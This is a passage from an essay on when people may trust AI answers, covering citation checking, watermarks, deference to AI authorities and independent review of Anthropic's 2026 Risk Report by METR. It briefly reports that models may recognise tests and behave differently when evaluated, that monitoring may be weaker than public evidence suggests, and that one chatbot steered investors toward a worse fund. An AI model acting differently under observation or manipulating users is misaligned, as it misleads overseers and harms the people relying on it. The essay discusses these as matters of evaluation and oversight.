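That is about a trillion times too few. He made the allowance of 16 because part of the procedure remains unexplained. The program, as reconstructed, accepts 21 seeds in his list, but only ten became published curves, and nobody knows why. A bug may have rejected the other 11, or the program may have skipped them while running some further test. Even if the NSA had chosen deliberately among the 21, it would have had few options.

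Most specialists already trusted the curves. In 2015 Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that the NSA was unlikely to have found a weakness that everyone else then missed for 15 years. The news removed a small doubt for people who accepted that argument, and it should have reassured suspicious people much more.

Less than seven weeks later, an NSA advisory showed that knowing where a claim came from can leave questions open. On 2 December 2026 the agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics meant to withstand quantum computers. It mentioned that AI companies had told the government of recent discoveries affecting some systems in use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials said there was no immediate threat. But Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the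 NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves such as P-256 are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". His main clue is a list of methods that operators should look for in their systems, which covers elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, reads the same list with less confidence. The NSA's earlier guidance already preferred P-384, so Hurst would expect to see it in the new advisory with or without an attack on the smaller curves, which means the list has a likelihood ratio close to 1. This is a good objection, but Valsorda has other clues. For example, the agency now permits a combination of old and new methods that it had always recommended against, which suggests that it is in a hurry.

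If Valsorda is right, P-256 is weak even though nobody planted the weakness. Curve25519, a rival that Bernstein designed, appears to have the same weakness, and it doesn't use the NSA's seeds. The clock readings were good evidence against a planted flaw, but they were not evidence about flaws in the mathematics that all such curves share.

### What a check is worth

Few claims have an origin that a reader can recompute. More often she gets a citation, which she can open or leave alone.

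Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time, and a reader who opens its citations finds support for 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Some wrong answers pass this check because the cited page contains the same mistake or the reader misreads it. Of 1,000 answers, 720 right ones and 60 wrong ones will pass. An answer that passes is therefore 92% likely to be right, compared with only 36% for one that fails.

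If a system adds citations to nearly all its answers, right or wrong, the presence of a citation should not change the reader's confidence.

| What the reader does | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a citation but doesn't open it | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Sees one, from a system that cites slightly less when wrong | 95% | 90% | 81% | 67% |
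| Opens it and looks for support | 90% | 30% | 92% | 36% |
| Finds support on two independent pages | 81% | 9% | 97% | 46% |

The value of the check depends on the 30%. If wrong answers found support as often as right ones, opening the page would not help a reader tell them apart. This can happen. Agnoli and colleagues found that in Google's health summaries, a match between statements and citations did not indicate accuracy.

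Whether citations help also depends on how often people check them. Kim and colleagues' participants clicked on a source about a quarter of the time. Suppose a reader opens a quarter of the citations at random, rejects every answer that fails the check and accepts everything else. She'll catch 35 of the 200 wrong answers and throw out 20 right ones, so about 83% of what she accepts will be right, up from 80%. She could lose that small gain if seeing so many citations made her careless about the answers she didn't check.

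### How AI systems come to cite pages

An AI system that searches the web produces its citations in several steps, any of which can go wrong. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process. Software finds documents that match the user's question, adds them to the model's input, and instructs the model to answer from them. The model then writes its answer and names the documents it is supposed to have used. A sentence in the answer may still disagree with the page cited for it, because the model can also draw on what it learned in training.

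Sadeddine and colleagues list some of the ways an AI system's citations can fail. The system may cite a page that merely cites the original source. It may invent a statement and attribute it to a real source, or it may invent the source too. An invented source is the easiest to catch, since a search for it will find nothing. Even so, lawyers in the American case *Mata v. Avianca* submitted court decisions that an AI system had made up, and the judge penalised them. The reader has to read the cited page to catch an invented statement. A second-hand source is harder still to catch, because the page does support the claim, and three such pages may all have taken it from one article that was wrong.

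Developers can reduce these failures by having a system first extract small pieces of information from the documents it has found and then build its answer from them. GINGER works this way, so each sentence in its answers starts from a passage. This makes each citation more likely to support its sentence, but the passage itself may still be false.

Researchers who grade citations check how many of an answer's statements have a citation and whether the cited passages are enough to support them. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If only one of an answer's ten statements has a citation, even a perfect one, the reader has to take the rest on trust and may not notice which statements those are.

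### Tracing text back to a model's training

When a model answers from memory, it has no list of pages to show. If a tool such as OLMoTrace finds the model's exact words in the training text, the match proves that someone wrote them before the model did. This is useful for spotting copied text or tracing a suspicious figure to a joke on a forum.

Finding a model's claim in its training text is weak evidence that the claim is true, since a popular falsehood will match many documents. Failing to find it is also only weak evidence against the claim, because a model can put a well-documented fact in new words, or combine two facts as Claude did when it named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Most people also can't search the training text of the model they use. Sadeddine and colleagues note that developers seldom publish full details of that text.

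### Signed files and watermarks

A photograph can carry a record of where it came from. A camera that supports signed content credentials notes the time and the device, computes a hash of the image and signs the whole record with a secret key. If someone crops the picture in a program that supports the system, the program adds an entry and signs again. A viewer's software later recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If even one pixel has changed since the last signature, the new hash won't match the signed one.

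A valid signature proves that whoever held the key signed exactly this file. The viewer still needs a reason to trust that person or company, and the signature doesn't show what was in front of the camera. A photographer can stage a scene, or use a camera that signs its photos to photograph a fake image on a screen. A real photo of a 2019 flood keeps its valid signature when someone posts it as a photo of today's flood, although a reader who opens the record may see the date.

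The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't include it, and many websites remove it when they compress an upload, so viewers can infer very little from its absence. Suppose 5% of genuine news photographs and 1% of fakes carry valid credentials. Someone who is 50% confident that a picture is genuine should become 83% confident on finding credentials, but should only drop to 49% on finding none.

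These signatures depend on the same mathematics as the bank's. The main industry standard for content credentials allows several signature methods, including one that uses the P-256 elliptic curve. If an attack on that curve became practical, a forger could sign any file in the name of a camera maker that used it, until the maker changed its keys and method.

A watermark sits in the content itself. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that separates methods that embed a marker in advance from those that infer a text's origin afterwards. A watermark is the first kind, so it works only if the developer chose to include it.

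One way to watermark text uses a secret rule that sorts the possible next words into two halves at every step. The model slightly favours words from one half. A person who doesn't know the rule will pick favoured words about half the time, so in 200 words a detector should find about 100 of them, give or take 7. If the model picks favoured words 70% of the time, the detector will find about 140, which would almost never happen by chance.

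If a student rewrites half the words, the count falls to about 120. About three in every thousand ordinary essays of that length would reach 120 by chance, so a teacher who treated that score as proof would eventually accuse an innocent student. A student could also use a model with no watermark, so, as with signatures, failing to find the mark is much less informative than finding it.

Even a perfect watermark would show only that a certain model produced the text. It would appear on the model's correct answers and its made-up ones, so it would help a reader judge whether an answer is right only if she already knew how often that model is right.

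### Whether readers use what they see

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) tested whether information about sources changes which answer people trust. Twenty-one crowd workers saw pairs of AI answers to 30 questions, with one answer in each pair better than the other. They said which answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair with added information and chose again.

Depending on the question, the added information was a list of passages supporting the better answer, links from each of its statements to a passage, or a note on whether the answer covered several aspects of the topic or only one. The worse answer came with a plain statement of its fault, such as having no traceable source.

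People preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without this help and in 165 with it. They switched away from the worse answer most often when shown links to individual statements (27 cases), followed by lists of passages (23) and notes on coverage (19). Those differences are too small to rank the three, especially since six of the workers made most of the judgements.

Workers used sources mainly for questions of fact. One wrote that the numbers in an answer couldn't be verified without citations. For questions like which Marvel film is best, workers said sources didn't matter, which seems reasonable. They also chose many of the worse answers because these were clearer or gave more practical advice.

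The result is encouraging, but the experiment made the task easier than it usually is. All the added information was true, and the system disclosed when an answer had no source. For two of the three types, having sources was part of what made an answer "better", so a worker would have scored well just by picking the answer with citations. If a commercial system attaches citations to good and bad answers alike, readers can't use them to tell which answers are good. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites controlled experiments that found citations can raise trust even when they offer weak support.

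PaperTrail is software designed to give readers more detail than a citation provides. It splits a set of scientific papers and an AI system's answer into separate claims and matches the two sets. It marks statements in the answer that no paper supports and lists claims in the papers that the answer left out. Its designers compared it with an ordinary display in which clicking on a sentence brings up its source passage.

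Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one with each display. One draft compared four papers on exploring and settling Mars, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism.

| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the AI's draft kept (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
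| Confidence in their own edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The researchers trusted the model less after using PaperTrail, but they kept about as much of its text. Only the differences in trust and ease of use were statistically significant. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think that people relied on the draft to avoid tiring work. Participants were unpaid and were advised to spend about 20 minutes on each draft, and many found the extra information cluttered.

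The experiment measured reliance by how many words people changed, though, regardless of what they changed. Someone who corrected a false figure and left everything else alone would look almost fully reliant. So the experiment shows that more detailed provenance didn't make people rewrite more, but not whether they fixed more of the mistakes. We also can't tell whether their lower trust was better calibrated, because that depends on how good the drafts were.

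### What people do in real conversations

Experiments show people sources and ask them to judge. Biswas and Lin studied what people do without an experimenter, using records of almost 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. They found 368,644 cases in which an AI system made a checkable claim and the user replied. They then used a language model to sort the replies.

In 28.7% of these cases, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on as if the answer were fine. Some of those users may have looked the claim up elsewhere, but the records wouldn't show it because they don't include clicks or other browsing. People who read an answer and left aren't counted.

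About 32% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. A person reviewed a small sample and found that about a third of the apparent appeals to authority had been misidentified. After adjusting for that, answers with such appeals still outnumbered those with web addresses by about 16 to 1. The true gap is probably smaller, because the saved records may have lost links that users saw at the time. Only 0.5% of the Perplexity answers in the records contain a written address, even though Perplexity is built around web search.

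Appealing to an unnamed authority, as in "studies show", is worse than giving a citation the reader never opens. A model can write the phrase with no effort, and the reader can't check it even if she wants to.

Doubt was also concentrated in a small share of conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned about 70% of the answers or more. These sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). One likely reason is that a person whose program crashes, like Goldman's owner of an air conditioner, finds out at once that the advice was wrong, while someone who asks about the history of Portugal does not.

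Biswas and Lin distinguish asking for support ("What is your source?") from disputing an answer ("The notice says Monday"). The difference matters for accuracy because a user who disputes an answer often brings outside information, while one who asks "Are you sure?" relies on the system that made the claim. If the system answers yes equally often whether it was right or wrong, she learns nothing from the reply. She would do better to ask for a source page and open it.

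### What the evidence-first view gains

Provenance gives a hearer the kind of evidence that Fricker and Goldman want her to have. If she can't judge whether a drug is safe, she may still be able to judge whether the claim that it is safe comes from a medicines regulator or from a company that sells the drug. But this helps only if she already knows something about the source. Everyone knew that the curve seeds came from the NSA, which some people took as a reassurance and others as a warning, much as Ruth and Omar would have. Naming the source more prominently wouldn't have settled their disagreement, because they needed to know how the NSA had made the seeds.

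The experiments give less support to the evidence-first view as a description of daily life. Most users don't ask where an answer came from, and NASA researchers with an unusually detailed display still kept most of the draft. A rule to open every citation would fail for the same reason as a rule to investigate every speaker. People can follow a narrower rule of opening a citation when a mistake would have serious consequences, and treating a citation they haven't opened as no evidence.

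Software could do some of the checking for readers. Łajewska and Balog's workers changed their minds when the display showed that an answer had no traceable origin, which took no effort to read. A system that flagged only its unsupported statements would direct people to the few that are worth checking. But people would then depend on the checker, which also makes mistakes. In tests, PaperTrail's method for extracting claims recovered 88% of the reference claims in one collection and 62% in another, although another language model had written the second set of reference claims and some of them may have been poor. If the software misses a claim in a paper, it may mark a well-supported statement as unsupported, and people who see too many false alarms will stop reading them.

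A citation can also protect readers who never open it, if other people do. Few people who rely on P-256 will run Valsorda's program, but enough specialists could run it that a false account of the seeds would probably have been exposed within a week. Similarly, an author who invents a footnote in a widely read article risks being caught by any of its thousands of readers. But a chatbot writes its answer for one person, and if she doesn't open the citation, probably nobody will.

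## Whether an AI system can be an authority when its workings are hidden

Suppose the thyroid patient types her symptoms and blood results into a chatbot, and it replies that her thyroid is underactive. Nobody, including the company that built the chatbot, can say exactly how it produced that answer. She wants to know whether she may rely on the chatbot as she relies on her doctor.

### A source without beliefs

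Philosophers disagree about what makes a source an authority. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) attributes to Goldman the view that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgements. A language model may have no beliefs or intentions, so this view probably excludes it. Rico Hauswald holds that an authority need only be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, which admits any system that is reliable enough.

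Lange prefers the second account. He points out that AI systems already give people useful advice, and that they make fewer mistakes than specialists in some narrow tasks, such as reading certain medical scans. He thinks we should reject any definition that implies such a system can't be an authority. But a defender of the first account could reply that people have mistaken a very good tool for an authority.

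If hidden workings disqualified a source, they would disqualify most human experts. A patient can't follow her doctor's reasoning, and many of Hardwig's 99 physicists couldn't have said how their colleagues got a given number. But Lange notes that a doctor's colleagues share his training and can roughly reconstruct how he got from a hormone level to a diagnosis. Even specialists can't do the same for many AI systems.

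It also matters whether an AI system is a testifier or an instrument. A patient trusts a thermometer because she assumes its maker tested it, and she doesn't treat its reading as testimony. A program that analyses a scan and outputs a probability is much like a thermometer. A chatbot is harder to classify. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) call its output "testimony-like" because it consists of fluent, often confidently worded sentences that people use in their own reasoning.

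The default-trust view doesn't extend easily to an AI system. Reid thought we may believe people because they tend to say what they think, and Burge treats an intelligible statement as a sign of a rational being. Neither reason clearly applies to a program that computes a likely next word. A defender of default trust could answer that the model learned from text by people who mostly did say what they thought, so some of their truthfulness carries over. That is plausible for questions that many people have written about, but much less so for questions where the model has to combine what they wrote in a new way. So even someone who rightly trusts strangers has reason to ask for evidence that an AI system is reliable.

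### Fluent text without testing

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a language model lacks the processes people use to test and withdraw claims. They compare human judgement with a model's output in seven stages, from taking in information to weighing values, and find a gap at each. For example, someone who hears "say that again and see what happens" can tell from the speaker's voice and face that it is a threat. A model that receives only a transcript may treat it as a neutral remark. When people are wrong, they also run into contrary facts and resistance from other people and institutions.

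One account describes text generation as a walk through a network of words, in which each step depends only on which words are likely to come next. Because this procedure does not distinguish true continuations from false ones, the account treats invented answers as a normal product of the system rather than a malfunction.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the term "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation and people feel that they know something without having judged it. A search engine used to give a patient ten pages and let her decide which to believe, whereas a chatbot gives her one finished answer. They think that connecting a language model to a search engine makes it more convincing but no more knowledgeable.

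Their description of this procedure is accurate, but it also matters how the model computes which words are likely. They say that models track patterns in text, not causes. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes an experiment that counts against this claim. Researchers gave a version of Claude the case of a pregnant woman with severe abdominal pain, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. Its top answer, visual disturbances, was correct.

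The researchers traced how the model reached this answer. The details of the case activated a pattern for preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, and that pattern activated others for its further symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia pattern, the model's top answer changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis, a bile duct disorder. If the model had merely linked words in the question to words in the answer, suppressing that pattern should have made little difference.

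People can also test a model's claims without knowing how the model produced them. Claude's account of the elliptic-curve seeds was convincing because anyone could run Valsorda's program to check it. The objection is stronger where no such test exists or nobody runs it.

Another objection is that no one is accountable for what a chatbot says. A doctor who gives careless diagnoses may lose his patients or his licence, and fear of this makes him more careful. A chatbot faces no such penalties. But a hospital can take responsibility for a system that reads its scans, as a laboratory does for its machines, and this protects patients if the threat of penalties makes someone look for mistakes and fix them. Someone who consults a chatbot may lack this protection, because its maker may accept no responsibility for medical answers. The objection therefore applies more to some ways of supplying AI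 than to AI itself.

### Lange's argument

Lange begins with the most deferential position, AI preemption, on which the output of a recognised AI authority replaces the user's own reasons. The main argument for it is the track-record argument that Zagzebski took from Raz. Lange thinks this argument is especially appealing for AI, because a system doesn't get tired, can improve quickly and has no social or economic pressures of its own. The last point is doubtful, because the companies that build and sell these systems do have such pressures, and one chatbot steered investors towards the worse of two funds by promoting it.

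He then argues that three familiar objections to preemption are each stronger for AI. The first is that an authority may have overlooked something the layperson knows. Because an AI system generally performs well and nobody can see its reasoning, users may assume that it has already considered everything they know.

Preemption can also trap people in a community with bad standards, as in Lackey's example of the pastor. Lange argues that AI can make the trap harder to notice, because software may control what people read and because a system doesn't show the hesitation or incoherence that can expose a bad human authority. The second reason applies better to a system that outputs only a verdict than to a chatbot, which can show incoherence. Theta's claim about Brazil's population visibly contradicted itself, although most readers missed it.

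The last objection is that preemption requires people to give up their own grounds for a belief. A human expert can usually offer other grounds in return, but a system that outputs only a diagnosis provides none. A doctor who stops using her own medical reasoning and adopts the system's diagnosis can no longer say what supports it. Chatbots do provide reasons, but these may not be faithful to how the answer was produced, so the doctor could end up with grounds that had nothing to do with the answer.

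Lange therefore prefers the total evidence view for AI. A user should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
4. The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

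In practice this is close to Grundmann's restricted version of preemption, which also lets a layperson stop deferring when she has evidence the expert lacks. A user who finds none of the four conditions defers. The rule doesn't cover what a user should believe once she stops deferring. If a system and an equally reliable doctor disagree, and she has no other evidence, she should be 50% confident in each answer and look for a further test.

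Lange expects his rule to keep human experts skilled, because they must be able to notice when a condition applies. He doesn't test this, and a radiologist who has agreed with a system a thousand times in a row may well stop looking closely. He also admits that few current AI systems would qualify as authorities. Medical imaging systems come closest, when they have a narrow task, have passed clinical trials and give doctors a way to question odd results.

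### Whether a user could apply the conditions

Of the conditions, the thyroid patient can make best use of the fourth. If she takes lithium, which can slow the thyroid, and didn't mention it, the chatbot can't have taken it into account. Lange suggests giving the system the new information and asking again. This works only if the system changes its answer more readily for good reasons than for bad ones. Karnatak and colleagues similarly ask that a system keep its warnings about its limits when a user asks for confirmation or questions the answer.

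The first condition is easy to apply to a scan reader whose maker says it is for chest X-rays of adults. A general chatbot has no such boundary, and it answers questions about thyroids and gearboxes in the same tone. The patient could look for a published test of the chatbot on thyroid disease, but that test might not have included anyone who takes lithium.

She can hardly apply the second condition on her own, because she sees only a few answers and can't recognise most of the wrong ones. Someone else has to collect the errors and publish them. The third condition leaves her with Goldman's problem of two experts, since she must decide who is comparably reliable. A hospital could do most of this for her by testing a system on its own patients and recording where the system fails.

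### One record for two kinds of question

A good track record seems to make inspection unnecessary, but a single overall score can mislead users badly.

Suppose a system is right on 95% of familiar questions and 70% of unfamiliar ones, and one question in five is unfamiliar. Overall it is right 90% of the time:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 76% + 14% = 90%

The system makes ten mistakes in 100 answers, six of them on the 20 unfamiliar questions. A user who can't tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones will be 90% confident in every answer, which is slightly too low for the familiar questions (95% correct) and far too high for the unfamiliar ones (70% correct).

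The system's score also depends on who uses it. Doctors who look up routine cases themselves and consult the system only about puzzling ones will find it less reliable than its published record suggests. The next table compares the system with a human specialist who is right 85% of the time on both routine and puzzling cases.

| Share of questions that are unfamiliar | System right | Specialist right |
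|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 85% |
| 20% | 90% | 85% |
| 40% | 85% | 85% |
| 80% | 75% | 85% |

Someone who knew only the two overall scores would follow the system every time, but someone who could tell familiar questions from the rest would follow the system on the familiar ones and the specialist on the others. With the original mix of questions, the second person would be right 93% of the time.

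Queloz and Beckmann raise a problem for a doctor whose AI model scored 95% on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. She could ask how the model has done on cases like hers, but which cases are like hers depends on what disease the patient has, which is what she is asking the model. She can still partly address this by sorting past cases by things she can observe, such as the patient's age and other medicines. She would learn more from a score for each group than from a single overall score.

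Karnatak and colleagues put part of the burden on the system. They adopt the philosopher Edward Craig's idea that a good informant must be right and must also show some detectable sign of being right, so that people can tell when to rely on the informant. Their framework therefore requires a system to be accurate, to communicate the limits of its competence, and to let users inspect and contest the basis of each answer. The system must also treat users as people with relevant knowledge of their own, which it would fail to do if it dismissed what a patient reported about her body.

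Suppose the system in the example displays a warning on 80% of unfamiliar questions and 10% of familiar ones. Its answers will be right 94% of the time without a warning and 78% of the time with one. The user now knows when to seek a second opinion, although the system is no more accurate than before. Karnatak and colleagues offer principles but no method of measurement, so someone still has to find out how often a given system displays warnings on unfamiliar and familiar questions.

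### When everyone has asked the same model

If the patient doubts the chatbot, she may ask other people, but they may have asked it too. Suppose the chatbot is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Each of three friends repeats its answer 80% of the time and otherwise works the answer out alone, with 70% accuracy. Each friend is then right 86% of the time. If three people with that accuracy answered independently and agreed, the patient could be more than 99% confident in their answer. She should be only 92% confident when these three friends agree, because if they are all wrong, it is probably because the chatbot was wrong.

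If the friends always repeat the chatbot, they always agree, but on an unfamiliar question their answer is still only 70% likely to be right. Their agreement therefore doesn't show whether the question suits the model.

This undermines Lange's third condition, under which a user should reconsider when a comparable authority disagrees. A second doctor who has consulted the same model will seldom disagree with the first, even when both are wrong, so the condition will seldom apply. The patient can partly avoid this by asking for the second doctor's opinion before that doctor consults any software. Consulting a different model helps less than it seems to, because models share training text and errors. Disagreement between two models is more useful to her than agreement, because at least one of them must be wrong.

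### Looking inside

Queloz and Beckmann think that trust should depend on what a particular model has understood. They say an answer shows understanding if it comes from "sound circuitry", meaning patterns and links inside the model that mirror how the relevant things in the world depend on one another. The model must contain this circuitry, activate it for the case at hand and apply it correctly, and no worse mechanism may override it.

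Two of their examples show why behaviour alone can mislead. In one, a small model trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative did so reliably, but it relied partly on the names of actors who happened to appear in good or bad reviews. Swapping a name often reversed the verdict. A test on similar reviews would not have revealed this reliance on names. In the other, a model trained on Manhattan taxi routes sometimes implied impossible streets, and its testers concluded that it was far from having learned the true map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from inside it. The model had failed to locate the taxi on the map when a trip was unlike those in its training.

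A model can have one ability but lack another that usually goes with it in people. GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then tried to rhyme "out" with "soft", and then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. A patient whose doctor gives a clear explanation of the thyroid has some reason to think he can diagnose thyroid problems, but the same inference is much riskier with a chatbot.

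Inspection is still a limited guide to trust. Queloz and Beckmann accept that the preeclampsia experiment supports trust only in that type of diagnosis in that type of case. Failing to find a mechanism proves little, because a model may have several ways to do one task. Twenty searches of a small model for the mechanism behind a task found multiple mechanisms that were each sufficient for it and had little overlap. The patient can't inspect the model herself, and if specialists do it for her, she has to take their word for what they found.

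### Inspection by others

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, which the report supports partly with experience of earlier models. This evidence is again a track record, and the report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

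Three members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version, which contained material missing from the public one. The reviewers therefore checked Anthropic's argument and evidence but did not examine the models for the review. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

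Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too reassured. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz had found the report reassuring only assuming that it didn't leave out the worst.

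The more often a reviewer would say "low" when the risk was high, the less a verdict of "low" should reassure an outsider. Suppose you are 80% confident that a risk is low, and a reviewer would agree in 95% of cases where it is. If the reviewer would miss a high risk 60% of the time, a verdict of "low" should raise your confidence only to 86%. If the reviewer would miss it 20% of the time, your confidence should rise to 95%. Jurkovic and colleagues' doubts about detection suggest that their verdict is closer to the first case. They deserve credit for stating those doubts, because a reader who saw only "low" would have given it too much weight.

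The reviewer's independence also matters. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and can have any powers it has revoked by the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

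These ties are a reason for the kind of caution Goldman recommends. They would be more worrying if METR had only praised the company, but in May METR (2026) had also found that part of an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The lack of staff and power is a harder problem, because even an honest reviewer can't report information she hasn't been given.

Anthropic has since given a METR team more access, similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious people or competitors if published, so the company lets evaluators see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could disclose the redactions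 and describe what was missing. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Greater access makes METR better informed, but readers depend more on its word because they can't weigh the evidence themselves. METR acknowledges that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. On the evidence-first view, readers need to know how often METR's past judgements have turned out right, and few are old enough to check.

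Evaluators also reach the limits of their tests. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Anthropic's Mythos 5 and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged, from wider evidence, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In a March review of an earlier model, METR (2026) had based its confidence partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. If people think a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, they have less reason to think so as tests become unable to measure its abilities.

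None of these reviews shows whether a chatbot is right about the thyroid patient's hormones, because METR was assessing whether models might cause a catastrophe. An outside evaluator could check medical answers more simply, by testing a system on recent cases that its developer had never seen, sorting them by type, and publishing how often it was right on each type. The patient could use those figures even if nobody could explain how the system worked.

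### What would settle the dispute

Part of the dispute is about what "authority" means. If an authority must have beliefs, a language model may never be one, but a patient could still have excellent reasons to follow its advice. She already has good reason to defer to an AI system that reads scans if it has passed trials on patients like her. If she asks a general chatbot about an unusual illness, she should discuss the answer with a doctor before relying on it.

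Researchers could test whether hidden workings matter in themselves by giving two teams the same AI system. One team would see only its record on each type of question, and the other would also examine its internal mechanisms. Both would predict which new kinds of question it would get wrong. If the second team did much better, a record would be a poor substitute for inspection, but if it did no better, hidden workings would be no more of an obstacle to trusting an AI than to trusting a doctor.

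Quattrociocchi and colleagues' objection suggests a different experiment, in which researchers challenge a model's wrong answers with sound evidence and its right answers with confident but unsound arguments. If the model withdrew most of the wrong answers and kept most of the right ones, it would be doing what Quattrociocchi and colleagues say a language model lacks the means to do. If it changed its answers equally often in both cases, its willingness to change them would be worthless as a check.

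Lange's four conditions need to be tested with ordinary users. Given a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions, one group would accept every answer, and another would use the conditions to decide which answers to accept. If the second group rejected many wrong answers and few right ones, people could apply the conditions themselves. Otherwise a hospital or regulator would have to apply them, and patients would need a reason to trust that institution.

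## What is lost by believing without understanding

Six months after her diagnosis, a thyroid patient feels well and wonders whether she still needs her tablets. She has believed, correctly and with good reason, that her thyroid is underactive and that she should take a tablet every day. But if that is all she knows, she can't tell whether feeling well means she has recovered. If she understood the condition, she would see that the tablets supply the hormone her thyroid no longer makes enough of, so she probably feels well because she takes them.

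### What a person who understands can do

*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) treats understanding why a moral claim is true as a set of six abilities. The list also fits the patient, who may know that she needs the tablets without understanding why.

| A person who understands can | In the patient's case |
|---|---|
| follow someone else's explanation | She follows the doctor when he says her gland makes too little hormone |
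| explain it in her own words | She tells her sister why she takes the tablets |
| get from the reason to the conclusion | Told that a gland makes too little hormone, she works out that its owner needs a supply |
| get from a similar reason to a similar conclusion | Told that a surgeon removed her cousin's thyroid, she works out that he needs tablets too |
| get from the conclusion to the reason | Reminded only that she needs tablets, she comes up with the lack of hormone |
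| get from a similar conclusion to a similar reason | Told that a neighbour takes a drug to slow his thyroid, she works out that his gland makes too much |

A memorised sentence would be enough for much of this list, but it would not help her with the cousin or the neighbour, because nobody has explained their cases to her.

Hills holds that a person can even know why something is true without understanding why. If a doctor tells a patient "because your gland makes too little hormone" and she believes him, she knows the reason, but she may have no idea what follows for her cousin. Many philosophers deny that knowing why and understanding why are different, and Robert Howell objects that knowing why takes abilities too. Hills thinks the important question is whether one person can pass understanding to another as easily as ordinary knowledge.

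Queloz and Beckmann list other accounts of understanding, which define it as grasping what would happen if something changed, seeing how facts connect, or bringing many cases under one rule. A patient who has only the doctor's verdict lacks understanding on all of these accounts.

### Whether a speaker can pass it on

A hearer can gain knowledge from testimony just by accepting a claim, but Hills compares understanding to swimming or riding a bicycle, skills that take practice and that hardly anyone learns from a description.

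One reply is that people learn from explanations all the time. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes testimony that a hearer mainly defers to from testimony in which speaker and hearer cooperate, and argues that the cooperative kind can be a source of moral understanding. The patient's doctor could ask her what she thinks would happen if she stopped the tablets, and correct her answer. She would then owe her understanding to him, even though she had done some of the thinking herself.

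This reply is consistent with Hills's view, since she objects to relying on a bare verdict but not to taking advice and talking a problem through. How much a few words help someone understand also depends on her background. A vet who has treated dogs with failing thyroids may understand her own diagnosis as soon as she hears it, because she already has most of the abilities in the table. A patient without that background may learn only that something is wrong with her neck.

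### Keeping reasons without relying on them

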